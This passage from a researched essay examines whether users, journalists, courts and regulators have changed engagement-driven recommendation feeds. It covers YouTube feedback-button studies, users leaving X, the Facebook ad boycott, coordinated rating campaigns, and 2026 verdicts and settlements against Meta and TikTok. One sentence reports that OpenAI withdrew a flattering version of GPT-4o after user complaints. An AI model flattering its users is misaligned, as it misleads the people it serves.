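Chung suggests that people who understand algorithms may become cynical and stop believing that their actions matter, a reaction similar to the digital resignation described earlier. The survey did not measure cynicism, and a single survey cannot establish causation. Another possible explanation is that someone who knows the ranking rewards replies has a good reason not to comment on a false post, because even an angry comment may spread it further. That would not explain a reluctance to report posts.

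By contrast, most of the Illinois Facebook users who answered the email sent after the FeedVis sessions said they had begun trying to influence what they saw. They had learned something specific about their own feeds and knew of things to try, whereas a young person who agrees that platforms use algorithms to increase clicks may lack both kinds of knowledge. Neither study asked about putting pressure on the operator.

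### YouTube's buttons

Pressing a button is the easiest thing a dissatisfied user can do. Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's feedback buttons with 22,722 volunteers in *Does This Button Work?*, a study for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. They had volunteers install a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The button sent YouTube nothing for one random group, and sent one of YouTube's own feedback signals for each of four other groups.

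Mozilla's research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each with one video that a volunteer had rejected and one that YouTube recommended to them later. They counted the later video as a bad recommendation if it was too similar to the rejected one. Mozilla reported how many bad recommendations each signal prevented.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
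| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that when the button sent no feedback, about 2.3% of later recommendations were too similar to the rejected video. If the percentages in the table applied to all recommendations, pressing "not interested" would reduce such videos from 23 in every 1,000 to about 20. A user who sees 200 recommendations a day would still get about four such videos.

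A YouTube spokesperson told MIT Technology Review (2022) that the controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. That reasonably answers complaints about topics, but not about channels. After volunteers asked YouTube not to recommend a channel, about 0.1% of later recommendations still came from it, compared with 0.4% when the button sent nothing to YouTube. Some volunteers may have gone back to the channel themselves. Tubefilter (2022) adds that the volunteers may not have been typical users, and that Firefox competes with Chrome, which is made by YouTube's owner, Google.

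"Not interested" worked much better in a test with simulated users. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, programmed accounts to watch 40 videos on one subject, such as right-wing politics, and then try to remove that subject from their recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "not interested" removed 88% of the subject's recommendations from YouTube's homepage. No method significantly reduced the recommendations that appear beside a video while it plays.

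The simulated users pressed the button every time the subject appeared on the homepage and watched nothing in between, which would take more self-control than most people have. Mozilla's volunteers, by contrast, kept using YouTube as they liked. Someone who rejects one video of a quarrel and then watches three others gives the software conflicting signals, and the operator decides which counts for more. The buttons may therefore work worst for users who want help to stop watching something.

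In a survey of 300 American YouTube users, Liu and colleagues found that 44% had never heard of the "not interested" button. Most of those who had heard of it had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness 3.4 out of 5. They thought "don't recommend channel" worked better, which agrees with Mozilla's results, but "not interested" worked better for the simulated users.

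Inconvenience also keeps people from using the buttons. Volunteers who could see Mozilla's one-click button sent about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, while a group without it sent 37. A few people sent so much feedback that this difference could have arisen by chance. When Mozilla left out everyone who sent more than 50 pieces of feedback, the rates fell to 50 and 23, and the difference was statistically significant.

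Even a button that works perfectly changes only one person's feed. An operator could add up the clicks and learn that many people dislike a kind of video, but it is not obliged to change the weights. A user who has fixed her own feed also has less reason to complain about everyone else's. Good controls could therefore weaken the pressure for a wider correction, just as Hirschman thought that being able to leave an organisation (exit) could make people less likely to push it to improve (voice).

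### Other feeds and written requests

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Companies have published little about how many people choose it. The best clues come from two samples that do not represent users in general. A third of the Douyin users switched off personalised videos once they knew how, and a quarter of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment already had the chronological feed.

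The alternative may also be worse in other ways. Facebook's chronological feed contained more posts from untrustworthy sources, and TikTok's non-personalised feed shows videos that are popular overall. A user who tries such a feed for a week and goes back has shown only that she prefers the ordinary one. She might have liked a third feed better, ranked by what people are glad to have seen, but the law does not require anyone to offer it.

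Some platforms have begun to let users say what they want in words. In late 2025 Instagram introduced a page where American users could see and edit the topics its software had inferred they liked, and YouTube began testing a feed that people can adjust by typing a request. A written request contains much more information than a click. But if someone asks for fewer arguments and more woodworking, the software still has to rank thousands of woodworking videos, and it may put the ones that keep people watching longest at the top.

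Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, used a mock-up of TikTok with sliders for how much each kind of personal data should affect the feed, and a diary of how the user's actions had changed it. The 19 people who tried the mock-up wanted this kind of influence. Interviews about a mock-up cannot show whether they would still use the sliders a month later, or whether the sliders would improve their feeds.

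### Leaving X

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 led many users to try Mastodon, a network of independently run servers with no ranking algorithm in its main feed. Mastodon's monthly users rose from a few hundred thousand before the purchase to a peak of about 2.5 million that winter, then fell to about 1.4 million by the end of January 2023. Researchers who followed 136,009 of the people who joined Mastodon found that many kept using Twitter as well.

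A second wave of users went to Bluesky, a similar service that lets users choose among feeds made by other people. It passed 20 million accounts soon after the American election of November 2024. The number of people posting there each day peaked that month and had fallen by roughly half by the middle of 2025. X reported to the EU that its monthly users there fell by about a tenth that winter.

The collective trap helps explain why more people did not leave for good. Dorian Quelle and colleagues tracked about 300,000 academics and found that 18% had moved to Bluesky by early 2025. The academics were more likely to move when people they followed had already done so. Academics may find it easier than most to move together, because they often know each other from conferences and departments, while people whose contacts don't know each other have no such group to move with.

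X has changed its ranking several times since 2022, but any link between those changes and users leaving is hard to trace. Musk had promised before he bought the company to publish the algorithm, so the release of the code isn't good evidence that leaving put pressure on X to change. Many of those who left objected to Musk's politics or to the return of banned accounts, which a new ranking would not have fixed. The people most likely to complain about the feed's conservative lean were probably also among the most likely to leave.

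### The advertisers' boycott of Facebook

Advertisers can pressure an operator more directly, because they pay for the service. Civil rights groups asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook in July 2020 in protest at hate speech. More than 1,000 companies joined, including Unilever, Coca-Cola and Starbucks.

The boycott hardly affected Facebook's total revenue. Pathmatics, a company that tracks advertising, estimated that Facebook's 100 largest advertisers spent 12% less in July than a year earlier, and some were cutting their budgets because of the pandemic anyway. But Facebook had over 9 million advertisers, most of them small businesses that could not easily reach customers elsewhere. Its revenue from July to September was $21.5 billion, 22% more than in the same months of 2019.

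Zuckerberg told staff that he expected the advertisers back soon and that Facebook would not change its policies over a threat to a small percentage of its revenue, *The Information* reported. Facebook did announce a wider ban on hateful advertisements in late June, as the first large companies joined the boycott, and said it would label posts that broke its rules but that it left up as newsworthy. In October it banned Holocaust denial. The boycott may have hastened these decisions, but Facebook was also facing an election, protests over the murder of George Floyd and a critical civil rights audit that it had commissioned.

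The campaign mostly asked for stricter rules about what people could post, and it got some of them. It did not seriously threaten the ranking of posts by engagement, which most of the boycotting companies had also relied on to reach customers.

### Raising neglected content together

Users can also try to change what other people see. If they believe the software is neglecting certain writers or musicians, they can agree to like and share those artists' work more than they otherwise would. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) use game theory to work out when this would succeed.

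Their model covers recommenders that predict one person's ratings from other people's. No software can learn everyone's taste in everything, so the model's recommender learns the strongest patterns in the ratings and ignores the rest. Suppose 25 popular books have 100 fans each and a niche book has 9. Every fan rates their one favourite book 1 and the others 0. The strength of each book's pattern, called its singular value, is then the square root of its number of fans, which is 10 for each popular book and 3 for the niche one. If the software ignores patterns with a strength of 4 or less, it never learns about the niche book and recommends popular books to the niche book's fans.

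Now suppose some fans of popular books give the niche book a rating of η, although they have no interest in it. Fedorova and colleagues prove that this is sure to work if η is less than 1, so that the helpers still get their own favourites, and if

min(10², η² × helpers + 9) − η × *A* × √25 > 4²

where *A* is the largest number of helpers who share a favourite book. Take 100 helpers, four from each popular book, who all give the niche book 0.8. The left side is 73 − 16 = 57, well above 16. The software now learns the niche book and recommends it to its nine fans, and nobody else's recommendation gets worse.

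The result depends on who the helpers are. If all 100 are fans of the same popular book, the left side is 73 − 400, so the condition fails. In this example the plan fails too, because the niche book's pattern has a strength of only about 2.3. The software can no longer separate the two books' fans, so it recommends the popular book to all of them. A campaign that spreads through one close community could therefore achieve less than one with the same number of scattered people.

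The proof assumes that most users and the minority like completely different things, though an appendix relaxes this. It also assumes that the helpers agree on a single rating, which they can calculate only if they know roughly how much the software ignores. The proof leaves out the time helpers spend and assumes that the software does not treat coordinated ratings as spam. Real operators do look for coordinated behaviour, partly because a seller with a thousand fake accounts could use the same method.

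The researchers also simulated a campaign with real data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and rate books. They trained a language model on the records of 85,238 users to pick two new books for each reader from a choice of four. They then retrained it as though 80% of the readers of popular books had also added a book by one of ten neglected authors. Before the campaign, the model recommended these authors' books to between 7% and 58% of the test readers who had chosen them, depending on the author. Afterwards the figure was at least 90% for every author.

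These are large improvements, but each figure comes from only 10 to 26 readers, and no real campaign would recruit 80% of the readers of popular books. The model might also have learned to recommend the ten authors to people who don't want them. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, but the accuracy test would rarely have included the neglected books among its four choices, so it could have missed this problem.

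In May 2020, TikTok users who thought the app was suppressing Black creators organised a day of following those creators and liking their videos. Readers on TikTok have run similar campaigns for marginalised authors. TikTok apologised to Black users on 1 June and promised to do better, but George Floyd's murder had set off protests across the United States a week earlier, so the apology is weak evidence that the company was responding to the extra likes. In a survey of 100 users of such platforms, Fedorova and colleagues found that 32 had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. They know of no large experiment that tests whether such efforts succeed.

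Such a campaign may put no pressure on the operator. In the example, the helpers add 80 points to the total of all ratings, so the protest benefits an operator who wants more engagement. The niche book's fans get a better recommendation, but the company has no reason to question the proxy that failed them. Withholding likes would at least lower the number the operator watches.

### When users have got their way

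In July 2022, Instagram backed down within days under pressure from its users. It had been testing a full-screen design and filling feeds with recommended videos from strangers. A photographer's petition to bring back the old Instagram drew hundreds of thousands of signatures, and Kylie Jenner and Kim Kardashian, two of the most followed people on the site, shared its message. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, ended the test and temporarily reduced the recommendations.

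The reduction did not last. In mid-2022, recommended posts made up about 15% of what people saw on Facebook and Instagram. By spring 2024, Zuckerberg said, they made up more than half of what people saw on Instagram. The company had told investors that recommendations were increasing the time people spent on Instagram. Users may have come to like the videos, or the change may have been too gradual for anyone to organise against it.

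This protest was much like the complaints that led OpenAI to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o. In both cases the change was sudden, people agreed that they wanted the earlier version, and the company still had it and could easily restore it. Users have few of these advantages when a feed has always worked the same way, or when nobody has built a better version. The people who left X had no common demand, and the boycott of Facebook threatened too little of its revenue.

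Users have therefore been better at reversing a recent change than at getting a company to adopt a new goal. This could be because they lack knowledge, because they cannot coordinate or because operators refuse. A platform could separate the first two explanations with an experiment that randomly assigns cities to four groups. Users in the first group would keep the ordinary app. Those in the second would get a clear explanation of what the ranking favours, and those in the third would also get an easy way to ask for a specific change. Those in the fourth would get both and see how many people in their city had asked for the same change.

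If requests rose only in the fourth group, people had mainly been waiting for each other. The experiment could also give some users in each city a control that actually improved their own feeds, then ask everyone some months later whether they supported a rule for the whole platform. If support were 50% among people without the control and 45% among people with it, fixing their own feeds would be making people less likely to support the rule. By the standard formula, a simple comparison would need about 1,600 people with the control and 1,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

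To test whether the operator itself responds to users, outsiders would need a record of what users had asked for. The operator could agree in advance to try any change that a tenth of users requested, and to publish how much each change raised or lowered viewing time and whether the change was kept. If the operator kept most of the changes that did not reduce viewing time and hardly any of those that did, it would be granting users' requests only where it had little reason to refuse.

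## Whether the press, courts and regulators change the systems

An operator that ignores its users may find it harder to ignore a newspaper investigation, a jury or a regulator. Courts and regulators can also demand internal records that users cannot get. But a fine or a bad headline does not by itself change what a system optimises, and when an operator announces a change, somebody has to check that it happened.

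### YouTube's borderline videos

In February 2018 *The Guardian* investigated YouTube's recommendations with the help of Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who had written a program to collect them. Many of the videos the program found were sensational or promoted conspiracy theories. Other critical articles followed, and in January 2019 YouTube announced that it would demote borderline videos. By the end of the year it reported the 70% fall in viewing time mentioned earlier.

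Chaslot, Marc Faddoul and Hany Farid checked the change from outside. For over a year, their software imitated a viewer without an account and collected recommendations from more than a thousand popular news and information channels. A second program picked out the conspiracy videos. Their share of recommendations had fallen by about 70% by May 2019, but it then rose gradually, and by early 2020 it was only about 40% lower than before the change.

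YouTube's figure could still be right, because it counted minutes watched and the researchers counted recommendations. A video that drops from the top of a list to the bottom still counts as one recommendation, but fewer people watch it. The researchers also could not see what YouTube recommended to people who had watched conspiracy videos for years. Even so, the study confirmed that the press had helped bring about a real but limited change. YouTube held back one kind of video but kept viewing time as the proxy for ranking the rest.

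### Corrections that Meta reversed

Facebook began working with outside fact-checkers in December 2016, after journalists criticised it for spreading false stories during the American election. When a fact-checker rated a post false, Facebook showed it to fewer people. From 2021 the company reduced the amount of politics in its feeds, and said users had asked for this.

In January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would replace fact-checking in the United States with notes written by users. It also said it would bring back political posts. Mark Zuckerberg called the fact-checkers too politically biased and said people were asking for politics again. When a reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to Trump's threats against him, Trump answered "probably".

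What users wanted may have changed in four years, but both times outsiders had only Meta's account of it. In May 2025 Meta reported that it was making about half as many mistakes in enforcing its rules in the United States, and that bullying and harassment on Facebook had risen slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Neither figure covers the false stories that fact-checkers used to rate.

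Meta made both corrections voluntarily, so it could drop them when the political pressure changed direction. A court can order a company to keep a correction in place.

### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, she said her addictive use of the two platforms had contributed to depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. She accused the companies of designing them negligently and failing to warn users about the risks. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled with her before the trial.

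Her lawyers pointed to features that they said would hook a child, such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. They avoided the content of the posts because Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users publish. Meta blamed Kaley's turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube said she had watched its short videos, the part of the site with an endless feed, for an average of one minute a day. But Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains that Kaley had to show only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor". She did not have to show that the apps were the only cause, or even the main one.

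The jurors deliberated for nine days and did not all agree. They awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and another $3 million as punishment, with Meta to pay 70% of the total. "We wanted them to feel it," one juror told reporters, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta's share of $4.2 million may have been too small for that, since the company took in about that much every eleven minutes in 2025, when its revenue was $201 billion.

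Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused Meta and YouTube a new trial in June, and by mid-July both were appealing (630 KHOW, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). The jury awarded money but did not order either company to change its app. The verdict matters mainly as a test case. Thousands of other people and school districts have brought similar claims, and a company that expects to lose many of them has a reason to change its design.

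### New Mexico's order

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about the dangers of its sites to young users. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second stage of the case without a jury, and ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance. States have traditionally brought public nuisance claims against people who block roads or pollute rivers. Biedscheid compared the harm to children with the pollution from a factory (quoted in Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*).

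Biedscheid also ordered changes to the apps, including warnings, limits on notifications and a maximum of 90 hours a month for users under 18. That averages three hours a day, but it would also allow six hours a day for the first half of the month. The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline, according to Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

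The order lasts five years, and Meta must report in writing on its compliance twice a year. The state had asked for an independent monitor, according to Source NM's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026). The court can learn from a company's own reports whether it has introduced a time limit, but they are a weak basis for deciding whether the limit helps anyone.

Biedscheid did not order Meta to change its algorithm, endless feed or autoplay. Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech as reasons he could not. In Los Angeles, however, Kuhl had let jurors award damages for harm from such features.

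### The states' settlement with Meta

A larger case opened in a federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey represented 29 states that had sued Meta in 2023. The states accused the company of designing Facebook and Instagram to make children use them compulsively, hiding the risks and illegally collecting data on children under 13.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company's research had found much higher rates of harmful experiences among young users than it disclosed. The states also confronted Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, with his public statements promoting the "Take a Break" feature. According to an internal document cited in National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*, 1.8% of teenagers used it.

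Meta settled on 26 August, before Zuckerberg could testify, and admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years, in a deal that also covered states outside the original 29. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The full amount averages $1.71 billion a year, which is under 1% of Meta's annual revenue.

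The settlement also changes what users under 18 get unless they or their parents choose otherwise.

| Feature | What a teenager gets by default |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook and Instagram combined | Two hours a day, excluding direct messages, unless a parent changes the limit |
| Use between midnight and 6 a.m. | Blocked, except for direct messages, unless a parent lifts the block |
| Numbers of likes | Hidden |
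| Personalised ranking | On, though the teenager can switch it off or a parent can require this |
| Autoplay | On, with the same options |
| Infinite scroll | Unchanged |

At the Los Angeles trial, an internal document showed that only 1.1% of teenagers used Instagram's existing daily limit, according to The Indian Express' *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement*. Making the limit the default should therefore reach far more of them. But the settlement leaves teenagers or their parents to switch off the personalised ranking, and the same evidence suggests that few teenagers will.

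The privacy campaign group EPIC makes a similar criticism in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). It says Meta can still use behavioural data to work out how to hold people's attention, so the system behind the harms stays largely intact. Spending two hours instead of four on a feed that ranks posts by engagement may do less harm, but it doesn't change how the feed ranks them.

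Meta owes about $5 billion of the settlement only if rivals such as TikTok and YouTube accept similar restrictions and make comparable payments. If they do, the daily limit would drop to one hour, and the night-time block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta's chief legal officer said the plan's success depended on other platforms following, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The condition protects Meta from losing teenagers to its competitors, but it is also reasonable on welfare grounds, because a teenager who reaches her limit on Instagram could open TikTok, much as the adults who left Instagram in the 2020 experiment turned to other apps.

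An independent auditor will check that Meta complies with the settlement. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the auditor can see raw data and internal documents and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that studies platforms, told them that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents will be able to see that an app locks at midnight, but not whether this helps their children.

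### Disputed science and free speech

Meta said after the Los Angeles verdict that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Research partly supports this. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the evidence did not show that social media changed adolescents' health across the population. The experiments described earlier found small average effects on adults' moods, so they cannot show that Instagram made a particular girl depressed, and nobody can observe how Kaley's childhood would have gone without the apps.

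But a jury in a case like Kaley's has to decide about one person, whatever the average effect is. Jurors can consider when her problems began, how she used the apps and what the companies' employees wrote at the time. Such evidence is weaker than an experiment, but courts use it in many injury cases. The claims that Meta misled the public depend less on the disputed science, because a company can misrepresent its own findings even if other scientists think the research was wrong.

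The free speech objection is that ordering posts is a form of editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects platforms when they choose and arrange posts according to their own standards. It left open whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave. If courts can punish a company for recommending posts too effectively, the company may remove anything that could upset young users, including advice that some of them need.

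The plaintiffs answer that they are suing over the product's design. Kuhl accepted this when she refused a new trial. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* reports that she wrote there was substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed Kaley regardless of its content. Meta replied that this theory was an attempt to get round Section 230 and the First Amendment, and said it expected to win on appeal.

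Design and content are hard to separate completely, because an endless feed only keeps people scrolling if they want to see the posts. Researchers could still test whether design has its own effect by showing two randomly assigned groups of users the same posts in the same order, and making one group press a button after every twenty posts to continue. If that group stopped earlier and slept longer, the endless feed would be doing some harm apart from the effect of the posts.

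### The Commission's objection to viewing time

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including their recommender systems. The European Commission can therefore question how a feed ranks posts, something Biedscheid thought he could not do. The Commission opened an investigation of TikTok in February 2024.

The European Commission got one change quickly. In April 2024 TikTok introduced a programme in France and Spain that gave people points for watching and liking videos, and let them exchange the points for rewards such as gift cards. The Commission threatened to suspend it, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU, a change that anyone with the app could check.

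The rest of the investigation has been slower. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not done enough about the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. In July it reached preliminary findings over addictive design at Meta. On 6 November it announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that TikTok's main feed also appeared to break the law.

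The November findings concern "rabbit holes", where a user who watches a few videos on a subject is shown more and more of them. A teenager who watches videos about losing weight may hate them, but the software treats her viewing as a sign of interest. The Commission says repeated exposure can increase anxiety and worsen eating disorders. It thinks TikTok did not properly assess this risk or do enough to reduce it.

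TikTok has a "not interested" button, but the Commission found that pressing it may not be enough to change the feed. SCL, a British organisation for technology lawyers, explains that the algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to their requests to see less of something.

A simplified formula shows how this can happen:

score = predicted seconds of viewing − *w* × predicted chance that the user presses "not interested"

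Suppose a user has pressed the button on a few dieting videos but tends to watch them to the end. The software predicts that she will watch the next one for 40 seconds, with a 10% chance that she will reject it. For a video about pottery, it predicts 25 seconds and a 1% chance. If *w* is 50, the dieting video scores 35 (40 − 50 × 0.10) and the pottery video 24.5, so she sees more dieting videos. The pottery video scores higher only if *w* is above about 167. The numbers are invented and TikTok's real ranking is more complicated, but the user cannot change *w* however often she presses the button. Mozilla's volunteers had a similar experience with YouTube's button.

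The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on what users explicitly ask for, make the controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. It also suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose recommendations. In the simplified formula, this would remove the first term, and the pottery video would rank higher for any positive *w*. The Commission therefore objects to a particular proxy, whereas the American settlement limits how long teenagers can use a system that still optimises it.

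Switching off the signal might worsen recommendations for the many people who never press a button, because how long they watch is the software's best evidence of what they like. Or the software might depend more on likes, another measure of engagement. TikTok could also remove viewing time from the formula but go on comparing versions of the feed and keeping whichever one people watch longest, so viewing time would still determine what the feed becomes. To prevent this, the Commission would have to look at how the company chooses between versions as well as at its code.

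TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The November announcement did not itself change anyone's feed. The findings are preliminary, so TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and reply before any decision. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok could also avoid a fine by offering changes, as it did in December 2025 in the advertising part of the investigation, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*.

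### How much public understanding mattered

Few of these actions began with users working out what a feed was optimising. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the states' investigation of Meta followed newspaper reports from 2021 about the company's own research on teenage girls. Those newspaper reports relied on documents Frances Haugen had copied. EPIC notes that the states' claims then depended heavily on further internal records, which the states got through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to hand over relevant evidence. The Commission's February findings on TikTok drew on the company's internal data, scientific research and interviews with experts.

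Public opinion probably helped in a more general way. Most American attorneys general are elected, and politicians of both parties can gain by protecting children. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 48% of American teenagers said social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age, but only 14% said it had a mostly negative effect on them personally. Such worry can support a lawsuit even when people think the problem mainly concerns others, but an attorney general can't learn from it which part of the ranking to change.

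The focus on children also limits the correction. The settlement gives nothing to a 25-year-old who cannot stop watching at night, although she has the same feed as a teenager and may have the same problem. Politicians find it easier to restrict teenagers' use than to tell adults that they are wrong about what is good for them.

Christiano expected public pressure for reform to be strong but badly directed. The American cases partly fit this, because they produced hidden like counts and limits on hours but left the ranking in place. But the lawyers and judges knew about the ranking, and New Mexico's judge said the law prevented him from changing it. Better public understanding would have removed that obstacle only if voters had also persuaded Congress to change the law.

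The jurors in Los Angeles were a rare case of ordinary people with time to study the evidence. They heard roughly a month of testimony and still disagreed. Researchers could use mock juries to find out what changes people's minds, giving some jurors a clear explanation of how a feed ranks posts, others the company's internal documents, and a third group both. If the explanation alone made little difference, leaks and court orders would matter more than public education, at least for cases like this one.

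### Measuring whether users are better served

If the new limit works, American teenagers will almost certainly spend less time on Instagram, but this would only show that Meta had complied. Researchers would also have to measure time on all apps, sleep and mood, and ask teenagers some weeks later whether they were glad of the change. Simply comparing this year with last year would be misleading, because laws, other apps and the teenagers themselves will have changed too.

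The limits end when a user turns 18, which allows a better comparison. Suppose users just under 18 slept 7.0 hours a night before the settlement and those just over 18 slept 6.9. If the two groups sleep 7.2 and 6.9 hours afterwards, the difference between them has grown by 0.2 hours, so the limits may have added about 12 minutes of sleep. Turning 18 can change people's lives in other ways, but it did so before the settlement too, so the calculation allows for that. The calculation would probably understate the benefit if 18-year-olds keep some habits they learned under the limits.

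Researchers would need Meta's help to find enough users near that birthday, and Meta would have to know their real ages. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the settlement provides for an independent research foundation, and Meta will share data with it from users who consent. These users may differ from those who refuse, so the foundation should compare how the two groups use the apps. It would also need records from before the limits began, for comparison with later ones.

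The Commission could ask TikTok for an experiment before accepting any new design. For six months, TikTok would give some European users, chosen at random, a feed that ignores viewing time and keep the others on the current feed. An outside team would count how often users in each group saw subjects they had rejected, and would measure sleep, mood and whether users moved to other apps. If the new feed showed rejected subjects less often but left people no happier, the Commission would have fixed the controls without showing that it had reduced the harm.

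The team would have to recruit people at particular risk, such as those recovering from eating disorders. Suppose the new feed improves the mood of 5% of users by 0.3 standard deviations and has no effect on the rest. The average improvement is 0.015 standard deviations, and by the standard formula the experiment would need about 70,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the researchers could recruit only from the 5%, about 175 in each group would be enough.
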